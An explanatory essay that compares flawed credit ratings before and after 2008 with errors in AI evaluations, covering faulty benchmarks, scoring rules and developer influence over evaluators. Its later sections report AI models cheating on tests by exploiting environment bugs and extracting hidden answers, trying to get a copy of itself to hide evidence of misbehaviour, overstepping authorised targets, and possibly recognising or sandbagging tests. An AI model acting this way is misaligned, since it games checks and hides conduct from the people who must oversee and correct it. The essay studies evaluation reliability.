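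A bank's trust in a rating also does not prove that the rating was honest. The bank would have bought the same bonds and lost the same money whether the rating agency had inflated the AAA rating or made an honest mistake.

Bankers' optimism is useful evidence of what a rater with no commercial stake would have thought. If people whose own homes were at risk did not expect a crash, an analyst with nothing to gain from issuers could easily have underestimated the risk too. Honest error could therefore plausibly explain much of the mistaken forecast of house prices. It does not explain why Moody's secretly loosened its standard for AAA, because that decision did not depend on the forecast.

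Foote and colleagues defend the agencies more directly. Issuers paid for the ratings of both subprime RMBS and ABS CDOs, but investors lost money on less than 10% of the AAA bonds from 2006 mortgage deals and on about 90% of the AAA tranches from that year's ABS CDOs. They therefore doubt that the fees caused the bad CDO ratings. But the fees could have influenced CDO ratings more, because analysts had detailed data on individual mortgages and much less evidence about how BBB bonds would fail together.

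Financial incentives may shape even sincere beliefs. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that bad incentives could have caused the managers' optimism, and cite Cole, Kanz and Klapper's research on bank loan officers, which examines how incentives can distort beliefs. People whose jobs depend on a boom may avoid asking whether it will end, and colleagues who share their hopes can reinforce them. A rating analyst could have come to believe in a low correlation in the same way. The conflict of interest would then have caused an honest error.

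## Reforms after 2008 and the explanation each assumed

Lawmakers and regulators changed the rules before anyone had settled why the ratings failed, so each reform rests on an assumption about the cause. Separating sales staff from analysts makes sense if fees influenced the ratings, while requiring agencies to document and test their models is a better remedy if the models were weak. Other reforms removed ratings from capital rules, on the theory that buyers had wanted high grades. Most of the US measures come from SEC rules adopted between 2009 and 2014 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

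| Assumed fault | Measure | What it requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | Separation of sales from analysis (SEC) | Sales staff may not help to set ratings or methods | Analysts can still learn which deals the agency lost |
| Conflict of interest | Shared deal data (SEC Rule 17g-5) | Issuers must let other agencies see the data they give to the agency they hire | Nobody pays for the extra opinion |
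| Conflict of interest | Rotation (European Union, 2013) | Issuers of securities such as ABS CDOs must change agency after four years | Hardly any such deals remain |
| Conflict of interest | Assigned raters (US Senate, 2010) | A public board would choose the first agency for each deal | Congress replaced the plan with a study |
| Weak methods | Internal controls and model review (Dodd-Frank and SEC) | Agencies must keep effective controls over their methods | The SEC may not judge the methods themselves |
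| Weak methods | Disclosure and track records (SEC) | Agencies must explain their methods and publish how past ratings performed | AAA failures are too rare to test a method quickly |
| Buyer demand | Dodd-Frank section 939A | Federal agencies must remove ratings from their rules | Investors' own guidelines still use ratings |
| Buyer demand | Insurers' capital rules (state regulators, from 2009) | Modelled losses replace ratings for mortgage securities | The new rules also cut the capital required |

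### Weakening the link between fees and ratings

The SEC barred analysts from negotiating fees in 2009, and in 2014 it barred sales staff from helping to determine ratings or design rating methods. A 2007 rule had already barred agencies from departing from their own methods based on whether an issuer paid. These rules make it harder for a salesperson to win a better grade for one client, but they do less about a lenient method that an agency applies to every client.

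Rule 17g-5 addresses ratings shopping. Since 2010, an issuer that hires one agency to rate a structured deal has had to post the data it gives that agency on a website other agencies can use. An agency that the issuer rejected for being too strict can then publish its own rating and warn investors. But that agency isn't paid for the work and may annoy a future client, and unpaid ratings have remained rare.

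S&P published an opinion of this kind in June 2010, on the first large pooled deal of commercial mortgages in more than two years. The issuer, JP Morgan, chose not to hire S&P because S&P required too much protection. S&P explained the strict assumptions it would have used. Six months later, it loosened those assumptions for the deals it was paid to rate.

The European Union's rotation rule covers re-securitizations, which are securities backed by other securitized debts. An agency that will lose a client after four years has less reason to please that client, though the agency's replacement still wants to be hired. The rule has had little effect because the market for these deals collapsed in the crisis, and the EU banned most new ones from 2019. The EU also requires issuers to obtain two ratings for structured products. Griffin and colleagues found that CDOs with two ratings did no better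 than those with one, which is a reason to doubt that this requirement helps much.

The most radical proposal was an amendment by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker, which the Senate passed in May 2010. A board under the SEC would have chosen the agency that gave each structured deal its initial rating, so an issuer could not have rejected an agency for being strict. This would have removed much of the incentive for ratings shopping and catering, but an assigned agency could still have used a bad model. Congress instead told the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

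### Controls over methods

Griffin and Tang found large gaps between model results and published ratings, with no record of the reasons. The SEC now requires an agency to record why a structured rating differs materially from the one its model implies. Examiners can use these records to check whether a committee had a good reason to depart from the model. The records are less useful if managers change the model itself, because the rating will then match the model's result.

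Dodd-Frank also requires agencies to maintain effective internal controls over how they set and follow their rating methods. But US law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of those methods, so an agency can comply while using a poor model if it documents the model and follows its own procedures.

### Standard and Poor's and the commercial mortgage ratings of 2011

After the crisis, S&P told investors that it had tightened its standards and made its analysts independent of commercial considerations, according to National Mortgage Professional's *SEC Reaches Agreement With S&P on Misleading CMBS Ratings*. A December 2010 change in how S&P rated commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) tested both claims. This change was separate from the conduct behind S&P's larger crisis settlement.

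S&P's model predicted that a loan would default if the property's yearly cash flow was less than the yearly loan payment and the loan was larger than the property's value. The model calculated the yearly payment by multiplying the size of the loan by a "loan constant", which covers interest and repayment of principal. In June 2009, S&P published strict constants for each type of property, including 8.25% for offices and 10% for hotels. From December 2010, its analysts used the average of the published constant and the loan's actual constant, unless the actual one was higher.

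Suppose a $10 million office loan has an actual constant of 6.5%, the property earns $780,000 a year, and S&P values it at less than the loan.

| Constant | Yearly payment | Cash flow divided by payment | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 8.25% | $825,000 | 0.95 | Default |
| Average, 7.375% | $737,500 | 1.06 | No default before the loan matures |
| Actual, 6.5% | $650,000 | 1.20 | No default before the loan matures |

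Fewer predicted defaults meant the AAA bonds needed less protection. On a Goldman Sachs deal in July 2011, S&P required 14.5% protection instead of the 20.5% it would have required using the published constants, according to the SEC's *Division of Enforcement's Motion for Partial Summary Disposition*. On a $1 billion pool, that difference would allow $60 million more AAA bonds. The change reduced the protection in seven of the eight deals that S&P rated with the new method.

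S&P did not tell investors about the averaging. In its reports on the deals, it repeatedly gave figures based on the published constants and said in one sentence that it would "consider both" kinds of constant. Several potential investors then asked why the AAA bonds in the Goldman deal had so little protection. Senior managers investigated, discovered the averaging, and withdrew the preliminary ratings on two deals, which delayed both sales.

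S&P had a group that reviewed its models, but the group had started with the older version. The investors exposed the problem by questioning a published number. This somewhat supports disclosure as a remedy because, although S&P's disclosure was misleading, the investors could still see how much protection S&P required.

#### The commercial setting

S&P had dominated the market for rating these commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) before the crisis, but in 2010 it rated only one deal. In November 2010, Barbara Duka, who ran the group that rated new CMBS, wrote that more conservative criteria "could impact the business". After loosening the calculation, S&P won eight deals by July 2011 and earned about $7 million from the six it finished rating. SEC staff argued that Duka changed the calculation to win back deals.

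But the extra business had other possible causes. The market was recovering, and S&P had lost at least seven assignments in 2010 because issuers disliked its contract terms, which made them responsible for the accuracy of their data. By early December, all but one issuer had agreed to the terms. The rise from one deal to eight therefore doesn't show how much business the looser calculation brought in.

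*Respondent's Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (Duka, 2017) points out that S&P already kept its commercial and analytical staff apart. Yet Duka regularly reported to her superiors on the deals her group had lost and the reasons, including S&P's strict standards. She also helped to identify changes to the criteria. Separating the two staffs could stop salespeople from voting on a rating, but Duka, as head of the analysts, still knew that strict standards lost deals.

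#### The settlement and Duka's separate case

In January 2015, S&P paid $77 million to settle SEC and state charges. Mondaq describes the SEC charges as the first against a major rating agency. More than $58 million went to the federal government, $12 million to New York and $7 million to Massachusetts, according to Retirement Income Journal's *S&P Ratings to pay $77 million to settle SEC and state violations* (2015). For the undisclosed change, S&P paid a $35 million penalty and gave up $7 million in fees and interest. JD Supra reports that it also accepted a one-year ban on rating this type of deal and admitted certain facts.

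Duka contested the charges. After a nine-day hearing, administrative law judge James Grimes found "no evidence she did so for a commercial purpose" in the SEC's *In the Matter of Barbara Duka* (2017). He found her negligent for failing to make sure S&P told investors about the change, and fined her $7,500.

The judge had reasons beyond Duka's own denial. Several analysts had concluded that the published constants made little sense, because nearly all the loans had fixed interest rates and a recession would not raise their payments. The model was predicting that every loan would default before it matured. S&P had also chosen the published constants by putting numbers on a whiteboard and agreeing that they looked right. Duka took the proposal to the official responsible for criteria, and the judge concluded that the official had approved it on condition that she disclose it. Her group was already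 short of staff, which made it less plausible that it was looking for more deals. After withdrawing the two ratings, S&P decided that the averaging was consistent with its rating standards and reissued the reports with the same levels of protection.

Some evidence counted against Duka. SEC staff asked why she had not adopted the actual constants if they were better. Nobody could explain why the analysts chose an even split. Mark Adelson, by then S&P's chief credit officer, testified that Duka had told him she did not publish the change because she did not want to explain why S&P used different constants for new ratings and for monitoring old ones. The SEC judge found this remark concerning, but not enough to prove an intent to deceive.

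After the judge's findings, the Supreme Court ruled in *Lucia v. SEC* in 2018 that the SEC had not appointed its judges properly, and the SEC reassigned the proceedings. *Defendant Name*, an entry in NYU's enforcement database, records a final order in December 2018 with the same $7,500 penalty.

In its settlement, S&P accepted that it had misinformed investors about its method. In Duka's case, the judge decided whether the SEC had proved that Duka, a manager at S&P, acted for money. Neither outcome depended on whether an agency with no stake in the deals would have made the same change. The technical arguments make it plausible that such an agency would have relaxed the published constants, though perhaps not as much as S&P did.

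The case is also a reason for caution about two kinds of evidence from before the crisis. Moody's hid its looser AAA limit from the general market, and Griffin and Tang found that a surveillance department used stricter assumptions than the ratings department. S&P's commercial mortgage group did both in 2011, yet a judge who heard 18 witnesses attributed the looser method to honest analysis. The evidence against Moody's remains stronger, because its committee minutes recorded a business problem as well as a technical one.

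Investors and issuers punished S&P more quickly than the SEC did. According to NYU's entry on the company, S&P was shut out of this market in late 2011 and tried to return in 2012 with new criteria. As part of the 2015 settlement, it paid another $15 million over misleading statements in an article about the Great Depression that it had published to support those criteria. Losing business gave S&P strong reasons both to restore its reputation and to present its new standards as safer than they were.

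### Taking ratings out of the buyers' rules

Before 2008, a AAA rating could sharply reduce the capital that a bank had to hold. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act told federal agencies to replace ratings in their rules with other measures of credit risk. Bank regulators now use formulas based on measures such as late payments in the loan pool and how large losses must be before they reach a given tranche. When a formula sets a bank's capital requirement, an inflated rating does not lower it.

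Private demand for ratings remained, and Section 939A does not cover limits that investors set for themselves. A representative of the insurer Aegon testified in Duka's case that for some portfolios the firm would not buy such deals if they were rated below AAA. A manager at Principal explained that clients limited how far below AAA his firm could invest.

#### Insurers and mortgage securities

State regulators set insurers' capital rules, so section 939A did not change them. The states had already begun their own reform in 2009, after mass downgrades made mortgage bonds expensive for insurers to hold. US life insurers owned $145 billion of private RMBS at the end of 2008. The industry asked for relief, saying that downgrades had raised its capital requirement fivefold, to $11 billion, in the first half of 2009, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Life Insurance Firms Seek Relief as Slumping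 Non-Agency MBS Push Capital Requirements* (2009). Two consumer groups objected to the proposed replacement for ratings, according to GlobalCapital's *Consumer Groups Criticize Insurers’ MBS Capital Proposal*.

Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory reform and risk-taking*, describe how regulators stopped using ratings to set insurers' capital requirements for these securities and also changed what the capital had to cover. Firms hired by the regulators estimated each bond's expected loss, and the capital charge depended on how the insurer's recorded value compared with that estimate.

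Suppose a $100 bond is equally likely to repay $100 or $60. Its expected payment is $80. An insurer that has already written the bond down to $80 has recognized the expected loss, so it has to hold very little extra capital. But it loses another $20 if the bond repays only $60. Insurers are required to hold capital mainly to absorb such unexpected losses.

Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022) find in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* that the reform removed the buffer against unexpected losses for mortgage securities while keeping it for other bonds. Insurers then became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets, and the difference was greater among insurers short of capital. To separate the effect of the rules from other reasons for holding mortgage bonds, the researchers compared securities on either side of cut-offs in the new system,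 where a small difference in a bond's value caused a jump in required capital.

In an earlier draft, Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020) put the capital relief at more than $18 billion. By 2015, mortgage securities made up 40% of the high-yield assets in insurers' bond portfolios, mainly because insurers had kept old bonds with poor ratings.

Keeping these bonds may have been a reasonable investment. Many downgraded mortgage bonds later repaid most of their principal, and forced sales in 2009 would have locked in low prices. But because of the lower requirement, insurers would have had less capital to absorb losses if the housing market had fallen further. The reform removed insurers' reason to want inflated ratings on these bonds, but they still wanted to hold less capital, and regulators allowed them to do so.

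#### Private ratings

State regulators still use ratings to set how much capital insurers must hold against most other bonds. Insurers have bought more and more private credit, meaning loans that funds and other non-bank lenders arrange outside the public markets. Many of these loans have private ratings, which only the borrower and the investors can see. An insurer has a reason to welcome a generous rating because it can then hold less capital, and rival agencies and researchers cannot easily check a rating that is private.

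Staff at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates the state regulators, have reported that private ratings tended to be higher than their own assessments of the same securities. Both are opinions, so the gap alone does not show which is wrong. In 2024 the association approved a procedure, due to take effect in 2026, that lets its staff challenge ratings that differ greatly from their own view. Unlike the 2009 reform, this procedure keeps ratings in the capital rules, but it subjects them to review by a body with no fee at stake.

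### Why issuers still pay

The issuer-pays model survived partly because published ratings are hard to sell to investors. Suppose a rating costs $500,000 to produce and is worth $50,000 to each of 20 investors, or $1 million in total. Each investor would prefer to let the others pay and then read the rating for free. An agency could show its ratings only to subscribers, but then fewer people could use or check them. An issuer needs a rating to sell its bonds and can pay the whole cost itself.

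The alternatives also have drawbacks. Agencies paid by investors would still have some clients who want high ratings. A public board that assigned raters would need a way to reward accuracy, and buyers might assume that the government stood behind its choices.

The SEC judge noted that seven more agencies had gained official recognition since 2003. Investors still generally expected a rating from Moody's, S&P or Fitch, but there was evidence that issuers who had one did not care which agency supplied the second. The new agencies therefore give issuers more choices for a second rating, which can make ratings shopping easier.

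### What later ratings can reveal about 2008

AAA ratings fail so rarely that a decade of good results is weak evidence that they are sound. Suppose a lenient AAA rating has a 2% chance of failing each year, because it cannot survive a crash, while a sound one has a 0.1% chance. The lenient rating would have an 82% chance of lasting ten years, compared with 99% for the sound one. An observer who began with even odds between the two and saw the rating last ten years should be only 55% confident that it was sound.

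The COVID-19 pandemic briefly tested CLO ratings in 2020. Griffin and Nickerson found that S&P and Moody's downgraded about a quarter of the loans in CLOs, but only about 2% of the CLO tranches by value. The agencies may have been protecting their earlier ratings or judged that the senior tranches had enough protection. Holders of AAA tranches lost no principal, but governments and central banks gave borrowers enormous support, so the outcome does not establish that the original protection was adequate.

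If ratings became more accurate after the reforms, the cause could be that the new rules reduced the influence of fees, that analysts had seen a national fall in house prices, or that lawsuits had made managers cautious. A new failure could likewise come from a conflict of interest that survived the reforms or from honest analysts misjudging another new product. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare agencies or deals affected by a particular rule with similar ones that were not, as Becker and colleagues did for insurers.

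## Measurement errors in AI evaluations

AI evaluations test what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Like credit ratings, their results can be wrong because of conflicts of interest or honest error, so even an evaluator with nothing to gain could get them badly wrong. According to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published by ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, such results inform the company's decisions about safety and model releases.

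### From a task to a claim

An evaluator starts with a set of tasks, called a benchmark, and writes instructions for them. The model then works inside a harness, software that gives it the tasks, supplies tools and limits its effort. The evaluator scores the answers and uses the scores to make a claim about the model. The table shows these steps for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, using details from *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

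| Step | Choice in FrontierMath | Possible honest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Original problems by expert mathematicians | The official answer is wrong |
| Instructions | A prompt that explains the tools, limits and scoring | The prompt omits something that the scoring requires |
| Tools and limits | Python, and at most a million tokens (pieces of text) | The limits stop the model from showing what it can do |
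| Scoring | One point for a correct answer, otherwise zero | The scoring rejects a good answer or accepts a shortcut |
| Claim | The share of problems solved | Readers take the score as a measure of some wider ability |

The software that runs a test can also have faults. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it found and fixed several in the framework it used for a coding benchmark. It also documented its hardware, because hardware can affect scores.

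### Faulty tasks

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix problems in open-source software. Each task comes from a real problem report and the human programmer's fix. The model receives the report and the code, and passes only if its fix satisfies hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI worked with engineers to review 1,699 of these tasks and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI suspected that the tasks were partly to blame. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, which an older model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 of those 82, the tests required details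 that a correct fix did not need. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the task description. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If the rest were sound and no model could pass a faulty one, a perfect model would score 83.6%, only slightly above the actual record.

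But GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which software version had introduced it. This is a sign of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include material from the benchmark. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the description for some tasks. Contamination raises scores, while overly strict tests lower them, so a score can contain large errors in both directions. An audit that starts with failed tasks is also more likely to find tests that are too strict than too lenient.

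OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the tasks. AI agents reviewed those 286, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Software engineers who reviewed the same 286 found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had passed, so the true figure could be higher.

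A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks. By the agents' count, only 531 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The engineers' count raises that minimum to 105. Some broken tasks have tests that accept an incomplete fix, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the 731 tasks. Models may also have found existing solutions. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

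FrontierMath had similar flaws, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted its problems. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI ultimately found errors in 42% of the 350 problems, and on 12 June it corrected 135 and removed 12. In the hardest tier, it corrected or removed 19 of 50. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same.

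The FrontierMath errors made models look weaker than they were. A bond issuer always preferred a higher rating, but a developer may want a high score to help sell a model or a low score on a test of dangerous skills to help justify releasing it. The direction of an evaluation error is therefore weak evidence of motive unless the test's purpose is also clear.

### How METR scored cheating

Even if every task is sound, the result can depend on how the evaluator scores the tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon". A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to an entire day.

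In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task did not allow, to get a better score. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

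| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three fairly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which would put the model's 50% time horizon below 16 hours. Either of the other two rules would put it above 16 hours.

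Each rule is defensible but has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure measures success within the rules, but the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts, though seemingly neutral, would make a model look more capable if it cheated most on the tasks it finds hardest. In this case, it also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

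METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, citing other test scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may be right, but it depends more on METR's judgement than on the measured time horizon, much like a credit rating set by a committee that departs from the agency's model.

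Time horizons are also hard to compare. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were almost no harder for the AI systems. Outside that range, longer tasks were steadily harder. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

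### Two test setups for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made up of turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and goals themselves. People can solve all of the games. In September 2026 the foundation that runs the benchmark tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, including these three:

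| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model scored much higher with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's setup than with maximum effort in the Standard one.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different developers' models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. Neither set of scores is wrong, but comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is a mistake. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9%, from the Provider Adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet had made the same mistake. In July, OpenAI's *How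 enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already attributed a threefold increase to retained reasoning and condensed conversations. Investors made a similar mistake when they treated Moody's and S&P's grades as equivalent.

To support a claim about safety, it is usually better to test a model with good tools, because people who misuse it can give it good tools too. An evaluator who tests only with a minimal harness could honestly conclude that a model lacks a dangerous skill it actually has.

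### Benchmarks and real work

Results from November 2026 suggest that models do worse on open-ended work than on tasks with clear answers. That month, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update included longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

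OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50% time horizon of less than four hours, compared with METR's lowest estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and OpenAI's figures are its own estimates. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

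Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice because they favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. An honest evaluator might choose such tasks because they are the easiest to score.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The model only has to detect signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario, and respond to them. It need not be conscious. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show "substantial situational awareness". OpenAI reported incidents to METR, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. These observations make evaluation awareness a realistic concern but do not establish how often it changes a result.

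For example, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra may behave better, and its score is not evidence that it recognised the test. But a badly behaved model could have got the same score by recognising the test and staying within its target for that reason.

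Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is as badly behaved as GPT-5.6 Sol was in this test, and a 50% chance that it never oversteps. If a badly behaved model cannot recognise the test, it has only a 0.14% chance of passing ten independent trials (0.52 multiplied by itself ten times). After ten passes, an observer could be almost certain that the model is safe. Now suppose a badly behaved model has a 10% chance of recognising every trial and behaving well throughout. After ten passes, the chance that the model is badly behaved is

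(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0014) / (1 + 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0014) ≈ 9.2%

A million passes would reduce this only to 9.1%. More tests of the same kind cannot remove the remaining doubt, just as adding more mortgage bonds to a CDO could not protect it from a national fall in house prices.

Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. METR found the visible faults of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had managed to detect them. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to evade detection. METR believes ordinary pre-release tests cannot settle whether a model has done so, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

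Evaluation awareness could distort tests of ability too, if a model deliberately did badly on a test of a dangerous skill.

### Comparison with credit ratings

AI evaluators have even less history to learn from than the rating agencies had on subprime loans. SWE-bench Verified was only 18 months old when OpenAI stopped using it.

Both fields also make estimates outside the range of their data. METR's estimate of over 270 hours is many times longer than any task in the suite that Transformer describes. Before 2008, forecasters had to estimate how a national fall in house prices would affect subprime loans that had never been through one.

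If a benchmark's official answer to a problem is wrong, every model that solves the problem correctly is marked down, so low scores from ten models are not ten independent pieces of evidence that the problem is hard. The FrontierMath corrections suggest that such errors distort models' scores more than their ranking. Ospina and Uhlig's results suggest that the rating agencies also ranked mortgage bonds better than they graded them. But a correct ranking is not enough when a safety decision depends on whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold.

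The comparison between credit ratings and AI evaluations also fails because an AI model can change its behaviour in response to the test. Underwriters could design a deal to suit a rating model, but an analyst's examination of the pool did not affect whether borrowers paid their mortgages.

A bond also has a clear test of failure, because investors can record the date of a missed payment and eventually add up the unpaid principal. No agreed event would prove that a time horizon of 11.3 hours was wrong. A serious accident could disprove a claim that a model was safe, but a year without one might be due to good safeguards, limited use or luck. Rating agencies could not rerun the housing market of 2006, but evaluators can fix a benchmark and run the same models again, as Epoch did with FrontierMath.

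### What published uncertainty can show

METR published three conflicting estimates and explained why it trusted none of them. ARC Prize reported both sets of scores, and Epoch listed its corrections. Moody's, by contrast, hid its looser AAA limit from the general market. The AI evaluators' openness is evidence that their errors were honest, because an evaluator trying to disguise a favour would have little reason to publish figures that exposed the problem.

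The support is only partial, because publication does not show how anyone used a result. ARC Prize labelled its scores clearly, yet the 99.9% score still spread without its label. OpenAI's audits describe flawed benchmarks but do not identify any release decision that a flawed score influenced. A developer could also have known about a test's weaknesses and relied on it because the result was convenient. Evaluators also do not always control what they publish. When METR reported on the pace of AI development at Anthropic in November 2026, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

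The best evidence of how commercial concerns affected the rating agencies' decisions came from dated emails and committee minutes, which investigators obtained only after the ratings had failed.

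## Developer influence over AI evaluations

An AI developer can choose and pay the people who evaluate its models, as a bond issuer chose and paid its rating agency. It also controls access to its models, so outsiders need its permission to test an unreleased one. Developers have good reasons to keep some control, since their training methods are trade secrets and a detailed account of a dangerous skill could help criminals. But the same control gives them several ways to change an evaluation's result.

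| Influence | How it could change a result |
|---|---|
| Payment | An evaluator that wants more work avoids unwelcome findings |
| Choice of evaluator | The developer hires whoever it expects to be lenient |
| Access | The evaluator misses faults in systems or records it cannot see |
| Test conditions | Weak tools or a short deadline hide what the model can do |
| Private repeat attempts | The developer tests many versions and publishes the best score |
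| Review before publication | The developer removes or softens unwelcome findings |
| Staff ties | Evaluators own shares in the developer or hope to work there |

### Fees, access and the right to publish

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to admit "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. The first evaluator it chose was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

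METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but it still depends on developers for access. In early 2026 it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. But they could redact their own information, and any of them could have withdrawn silently partway through.

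METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good relations with the AI companies had affected its judgement calls. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions. Its account is good evidence that dependence on access can influence an evaluator, but readers cannot check how much this affected the report.

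*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control over a test's design from control over the computers, model access and funding needed to run it. In 12 African evaluation projects, evaluators who controlled only the design were never more than partly independent. This follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which requires evaluators to be able to repeat and sustain their tests.

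The right to publish has also caused disputes. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence for embedded evaluators in September 2026, but on 5 October they were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve the full text. Such disputes are hard for outsiders to judge, because a trade secret may also be evidence of risk.

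Evaluators' personal ties to developers can affect their evaluations even if no money changes hands. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff. Shared friends and beliefs could lead evaluators to make the same honest mistakes as developers.

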